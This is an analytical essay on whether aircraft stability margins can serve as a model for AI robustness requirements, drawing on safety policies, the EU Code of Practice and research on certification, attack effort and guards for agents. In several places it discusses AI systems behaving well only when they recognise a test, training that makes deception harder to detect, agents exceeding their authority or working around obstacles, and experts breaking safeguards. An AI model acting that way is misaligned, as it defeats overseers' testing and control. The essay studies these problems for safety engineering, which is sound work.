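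The 6× buffer had already been gone for 16 months when version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July 2026 contains neither the buffer nor the fourfold interval. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than a fixed set of controls for each future level of ability.

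The 2023 policy also came close to setting a figure for expert effort. Before deploying a model at the next level of risk, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic without getting seriously harmful help. The UK institute's experts later needed 7 hours to succeed with some models, which would fall well short of that standard, although the two tests may have defined success differently.

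Anthropic's present policy defines minimum robustness relative to an earlier system. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company says it will keep safeguards that include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first filters of that name. Anthropic can apply this standard without choosing a number, but an outsider who wants to check it needs to know how well the original filters performed and against which attacks.

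## Whether stability margins are a template for AI requirements

Developers and testers already measure the robustness of AI systems. A regulator who wanted to require a minimum on such a measure, as the Air Force did with a 6 dB gain margin and a 45-degree phase margin, would need reasons to expect that approach to work for AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes flight control among the fields whose safety engineering is relevant to AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems as critical as aircraft should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft. It calls for each system to have a quantitative guarantee. A mathematical model describes how the system affects the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit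 on the probability that it does not.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, count eight steps in engineering critical systems such as flight control, and find only three of them in this proposal. The missing steps include hazard analysis and the check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. They trace modern aircraft failures to that check, and none to verifying a system against its requirements. Measuring a margin is part of verification, so even a perfectly verified margin could protect against the wrong danger.

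In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) want general definitions of stability and robustness for AI, like those in control engineering. They warn that the methods do not transfer directly, because control engineers start from explicit equations, which a trained network does not provide. Stability in control concerns how a system moves over time, while AI researchers have mostly used the word for a model that still works when the data change.

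None of these authors proposes the stability margin itself as a template. The case for it is a reconstruction, and it needs five premises:

1. Testers can put the failure that matters on a scale of increasing disturbance and measure where it begins.
2. A system that tolerates the tested disturbance also tolerates the untested variation it meets in service.
3. An authority may set the threshold from experience before theory can justify it.
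4. Someone other than the developer can check the threshold at a bearable cost.
5. An authority can enforce it and grant reasoned exceptions.

### A scale with a boundary

Aircraft engineers can find a loop's gain margin by raising the gain in a model until an oscillation no longer dies away. An image classifier has a similar boundary for each image, which is the smallest change that alters its answer. Its accuracy falls steadily as the permitted change grows because accuracy is an average over many images with different boundaries. The proportion of stable aircraft in a fleet with different gain margins would also fall steadily as the gain was raised.

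It is harder to find a scale for language models and agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) borrows one from control theory. It gives every situation a safety margin ℓ, which is negative if a failure has occurred, and defines the value of the present situation as

V = max (min ℓ).

The minimum is over all future times, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The agent can stay safe only if V is at least zero. Suppose an agent pays bills from an account that holds 500 euros and must not go overdrawn. Today's margin is 500. If a payment of 600 euros will go out tomorrow and the agent can neither stop it nor bring in money, V is −100, and the agent is already outside its safe set.

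*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) bounds how much of a model's margin remains as a conversation continues. In each turn, the model keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its margin with a probability of at least β. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.99, there is at least a 90 percent chance that 35 percent of the margin remains after ten turns. After 50 turns, the guarantee falls to a 61 percent chance that 0.5 percent remains. In the experiments, α and β are estimated from sampled conversations, so the estimates may not hold if an attacker finds an unusual conversation.

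The closest analogues of the aircraft margin apply to AI systems in an actual control loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats a language model's mistakes as a disturbance to a loop that is stable without them. The complete system then stays near its intended behaviour if the mistakes have a known upper limit. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) defines gain, phase and delay margins for a safety filter, a program that corrects a controller's commands to keep the system out of danger. Strengthening the correction preserves safety but may not preserve stability, so one gain margin would not necessarily cover both.

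All of these scales need a definition of failure. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* argues that this requirement makes the comparison fail for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the work of a talented person in almost any field. Engineers know exactly what a sensor should measure and how much noise is acceptable, but nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

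A regulator could reply that it only has to specify what the AI must not do. The essay addresses this objection, arguing that nobody has the engineering understanding needed to guarantee "don't break the law" either. That argument is persuasive for a general prohibition but weaker for a narrow one, such as never moving money out of a particular account, where testers can recognise a failure without understanding the AI's plans.

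### From tested to untested variation

For a single linear loop, a margin covers changes that nobody tested, because a heavier load, a worn linkage and a slower computer all affect stability through the loop's gain and phase. Engineers only have to foresee how far the gain and phase might move, not what will move them.

The size of a change in pixel values has no comparable role. In a 32-by-32 image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel can change 32 pixels, or 96 color values, from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 size of this change is √96, or about 9.8. A certified radius of 108/255 is about 0.42, so the certificate does not cover this shift, which makes no difference to a person but is about 23 times the radius.

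One remedy is to test each kind of variation separately, as the military table does for different frequencies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields for four properties of a reliable agent: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists variations for testing robustness, including paraphrased instructions, changed formatting and tools that fail. A table with a row for each variation would be useful, but it would cover only those listed.

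The list also depends on where the system will work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads and speed limits for a self-driving car. Work on the safety of the most advanced models is usually not tied to a particular application. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA also assesses software in context: it certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of them. A robustness figure for a general-purpose model is therefore like a gain margin for a flight computer before anyone has chosen the aircraft.

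### Attackers, recognised tests and fitted metrics

Unlike wear on an aircraft, an attacker searches for the weakest part of a safeguard. If a safeguard fails against one type of request in 1,000, ordinary users will rarely encounter the weakness, but an attacker can try all 1,000 types. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

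Control engineers can answer this objection because the disk margin and μ analysis already calculate the worst combination of errors within stated limits. A certified radius similarly comes with a proof that covers every attack on an image up to a given size. The objection is therefore valid against a success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks, but not against a certified radius.

Where no proof is possible, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the design basis threat from the nuclear industry. Engineers decide in advance which attacks a plant must withstand, just as they plan for the largest credible tsunami. The UK AI Security Institute's results give this approach some support. The time its experts needed to break a system's safeguards rose from minutes to hours, so engineering can make attacks harder. But they still broke the safeguards of every system they tested, so a claim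 that any of these safeguards stopped all attackers would have been false.

An AI system, unlike a wing, may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a deceptive system could detect features found only in the test environment and behave well only there. Anthropic acknowledges the same possibility in its policy. Neither source measures how often this happens.

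Even so, the effect on a numerical margin is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent may exceed its authority in at most 1 run in 1,000, and a regulator adds a margin of a factor of 2 by requiring at most 1 in 2,000 in tests. If the agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is a tenth of the true rate. An agent that barely passes would exceed its authority in 1 run in 200, five times the limit.

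Testers can reduce this error by using tasks copied from real work and by comparing test results with records of what the agent does in service. NASA similarly used the X-43A's flights to check the predicted margins. For rare and serious violations, the comparison comes too late, because it requires violations to have already happened in service.

Developers can also fit a design to the test. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer that does not speak for the whole institute, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident as soon as the car moves, while a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. The essay argues that training an AI to pass tests for deception also trains it to get better at evading them, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

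The essay does not measure this effect, but European rules already take it into account. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's rules for the most advanced models. Developers who sign the Code must describe the limitations of their safeguards, such as that training on undesirable behaviour may make later instances harder to identify.

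In flight control, too, a design can satisfy the metric without being robust. An optimiser can produce a loop that meets the separate gain and phase margin requirements but is still fragile. Engineers can detect this with the disk margin, which measures tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. AI testers can keep some tests secret and change them often, but they have no equivalent calculation to show what the tests still miss.

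### A threshold before a theory

The Air Force chose its margins mainly because earlier aircraft with similar values had flown well. An authority could set AI requirements the same way only if there were a comparable record for earlier AI systems. According to the MIRI essay, safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of what causes failures, while AI developers have benchmarks.

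The record of common failures could grow quickly. The Air Force's reliability requirement for large aircraft was based on 1.83 million flights over more than 11 years. An AI system that handles a million tasks a day would complete about 100 times as many in six months. If developers recorded every failure together with the model's robustness score at the time, they could look for the score below which failures become more common, a comparison the Air Force never made for its margins.

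However, the record applies to only one model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which is frozen after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) gives a mathematical example, a method that guarantees a safety margin for generated text only under a condition that engineers have to recheck for each trained model.

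Experience could still carry over if the relationship between score and failures stayed the same from one model to the next. The 6 dB rule remained in use through many changes of aircraft for this reason. Developers could test whether any AI measure has that property by predicting a new model's failures from its score before release.

Engineers cannot derive a threshold for a catastrophe that has not happened from ordinary use, however extensive. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show the harm involved in learning from failure. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade only after engineers understood the theory better. Society could survive those collapses and learn from them.

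Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that theory can fill the gap. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) is sceptical that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof about a model of the world still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

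Dickson's criticism applies less to margins than to proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him as saying that it would be much more reasonable to use formal models for very rough estimates of "tolerances or failure rates". A 6 dB margin is a rough tolerance.

The reply to the critics also proposes deliberately cautious models, which are somewhat like a margin. Such a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not what it will be. This builds the allowance for error into the calculation, while a stability margin adds it at the end. Either way, someone has to decide how large the allowance should be, and a proof cannot determine that if the error comes from something the model leaves out.

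A regulator could also limit the risk of harm directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss limits such as how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than limits on a model's capabilities. The Air Force used both approaches, setting an acceptable rate of aircraft losses for reliability and a technical margin for stability.

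### Checking by outsiders

An outside engineer can recalculate a gain margin from the aircraft's equations and check it against flight data. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers of learned systems currently have to rely on black-box tests, which give very low confidence. They think critical systems need different methods, because trying harder with everyday ones is not enough.

Aviation typically requires that a system's worst failures occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A million copies of an AI system could run that many hours in about four months, but the result would not apply to real use if the test conditions were different.

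Disagreement between testers is a problem for less demanding requirements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that decisions about which agent is better, or whether to deploy one, vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge, among other things. If two competent testers typically get violation rates that differ by a factor of 1.5, a required factor of 2 leaves only a factor of 1.33 for all other sources of error combined.

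A standard could reduce the disagreement by specifying the tasks and how they are judged, although fixed tasks are easier to train for. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that standards for cars and aircraft software define how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

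### Enforcement and exceptions

The European Code of Practice contains most of what an authority would need to enforce a margin. Developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk and apply their criteria for acceptable risk with a "safety margin", and they may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They must report the details of the margin to the European AI Office, and for their most capable models they must generally update the report at least every six months.

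The Code also requires the margin to allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. The Air Force gave a similar list of errors for aircraft. Unlike the Air Force, the Code does not specify a number for the margin, so each developer chooses one and justifies it.

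A military contractor could do this too, but the buying office had to approve the contractor's assumptions, and the resulting margin had to be at least half the standard one. The Code has no such minimum, and adding one would be difficult because the developers use different scales and there is no specified margin to halve.

One part of the Code allows exceptions. A developer may replace a listed measure against model theft with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report. This resembles the tailoring of a military specification. The chairs who led the drafting assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, few enough for an authority to examine each request individually, as EASA does with aircraft. They also called for many more technical staff at the AI Office.

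The AI Act's obligations are mandatory, but signing the Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Outside Europe, company policies are often the main source of limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such a policy. Anthropic's sixfold buffer shows the weakness of relying on these policies, because Anthropic set the requirement and could remove it without needing permission from anyone who would bear the risk.

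### An image classifier with a certified radius

Suppose a railway uses a classifier to recognise signals from a camera, and a regulator requires correct answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 95 percent of test images. The radius has a clear scale and is a proven lower limit on how much an image must change to alter the classifier's answer. An outside tester could check it with randomised smoothing without seeing the network's weights, because the method needs only the network's answers to many noisy copies of each image. The regulator could also grant an exception for a particular camera or route.

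The requirement fails mainly because the radius does not predict performance in service. Fog, dirt on the lens and an unusual viewing angle can each change the image by more than 0.5. The radius would be more useful against electronic noise in the camera, which changes each number in the image slightly. Engineers could measure that noise on real trains and require, for example, a radius twice the largest value they found. The margin would then have a known purpose, and separate tests would cover fog and dirt.

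### The half-gain rule for a safeguard

NASA's rule limited the gain in flight to half the gain at which the aircraft oscillated on the ground. Under a similar rule for a safeguard against misuse, testers would measure the effort needed to break it and require this to be at least twice the effort expected from attackers. If specialists need 7 hours to break the safeguard, it would be acceptable where attackers are expected to give up within 3.5 hours.

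The protection a factor of 2 gives, if any, depends on how widely the times vary. If every attacker needs between 6 and 8 hours, nobody succeeds within 3.5 hours. But finding an attack may be largely a matter of luck. Suppose the chance of success is the same in every hour, with an average time of 7 hours. The chance of success within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/7), which is 39 percent for 3.5 hours. The table shows the effect of larger factors under the same assumption.

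| Average time to break the safeguard, divided by the time each attacker spends | Chance that one attacker succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The last column has no counterpart in an aircraft. The efforts of a hundred attackers add up, but an aircraft whose gain is 50 percent too high is no closer to instability when ninety-nine others have the same error.

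To choose the factor, a regulator would therefore have to know how many people attack a safeguard, how long they persist and how widely their results vary. It would also have to estimate how long a less skilled attacker would need from the hours a specialist took, and allow for better tools. If new tools halve the necessary time every six months, a factor of 2 will leave no margin by the time the next report under the European Code is due.

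Past tests could help set the margin. For each earlier safeguard, testers could compare the time their own experts needed with the time outsiders needed after release. Suppose outsiders take the same time on average, but the results typically scatter by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the scatter follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a margin of about a factor of 3.1 would be enough in 95 percent of cases. Developers who follow the Code already consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past, so collecting these figures would be a natural step.

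Checking a modest requirement looks feasible. If 59 specialists independently spend 7 hours each trying to break a safeguard and all fail, that shows with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of specialists can break it in that time. The test would take 413 hours of work, or about ten weeks for one person. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 specialists and 21,000 hours, and there may not be that many people with the necessary skill.

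NASA also had the advantage of controlling the gain in flight. A company cannot control how long attackers persist, but it can limit what they try. If it blocks an account after 20 requests that its monitors flag as suspicious, a version of the half-gain rule would require the safeguard to withstand 40 such requests. The company would set the 20-request limit itself. The limit would not stop attackers who use many accounts or avoid the monitors. It is also useless for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot block people from using it.

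### An agent that must stay within its authority

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker, so testers would have to vary something else. They could add obstacles that the agent can overcome only by breaking a rule, such as a missing password or a locked file. But more obstacles may not make a violation more likely. An agent might respect three explicit refusals but work around one broken tool because it takes the obstacle for a technical fault. Some flight control loops are also unstable at low gain and stable at high gain, but engineers can identify them using Nyquist's criterion.

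A limit on the rate of violations needs no scale but does not account for their severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. If 999 violations cost 10 euros each and one costs a million, preventing 500 of the 10-euro violations halves the violation rate but reduces the total cost by only 0.5 percent.

For components that nobody fully understands, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a guard, a simpler and well-tested program that checks each action. The company would then set requirements for the guard, and outsiders could test it without predicting the agent's behaviour. If the agent attempts a violation in 1 run in 1,000 and the guard misses 1 violation in 1,000, a violation would get through in one run in a million, provided the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition in a similar calculation,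 and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume it. The condition would fail if the agent kept trying until the guard let something through.

A guard can also ensure that the company can recover. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced controller may act freely as long as a simpler backup could still return the system to safety. For an agent that manages files, the backup might be copies that the company keeps for 48 hours. If the company's monitors find every unauthorised deletion within 24 hours, the detection time could double before any file was permanently lost.

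This is close to a delay margin, and an auditor could check it by deleting test files and timing the response. This margin works only for actions the company can reverse. An agent that sends customer records to a stranger leaves no such margin, so the guard has to stop the message before it goes out.
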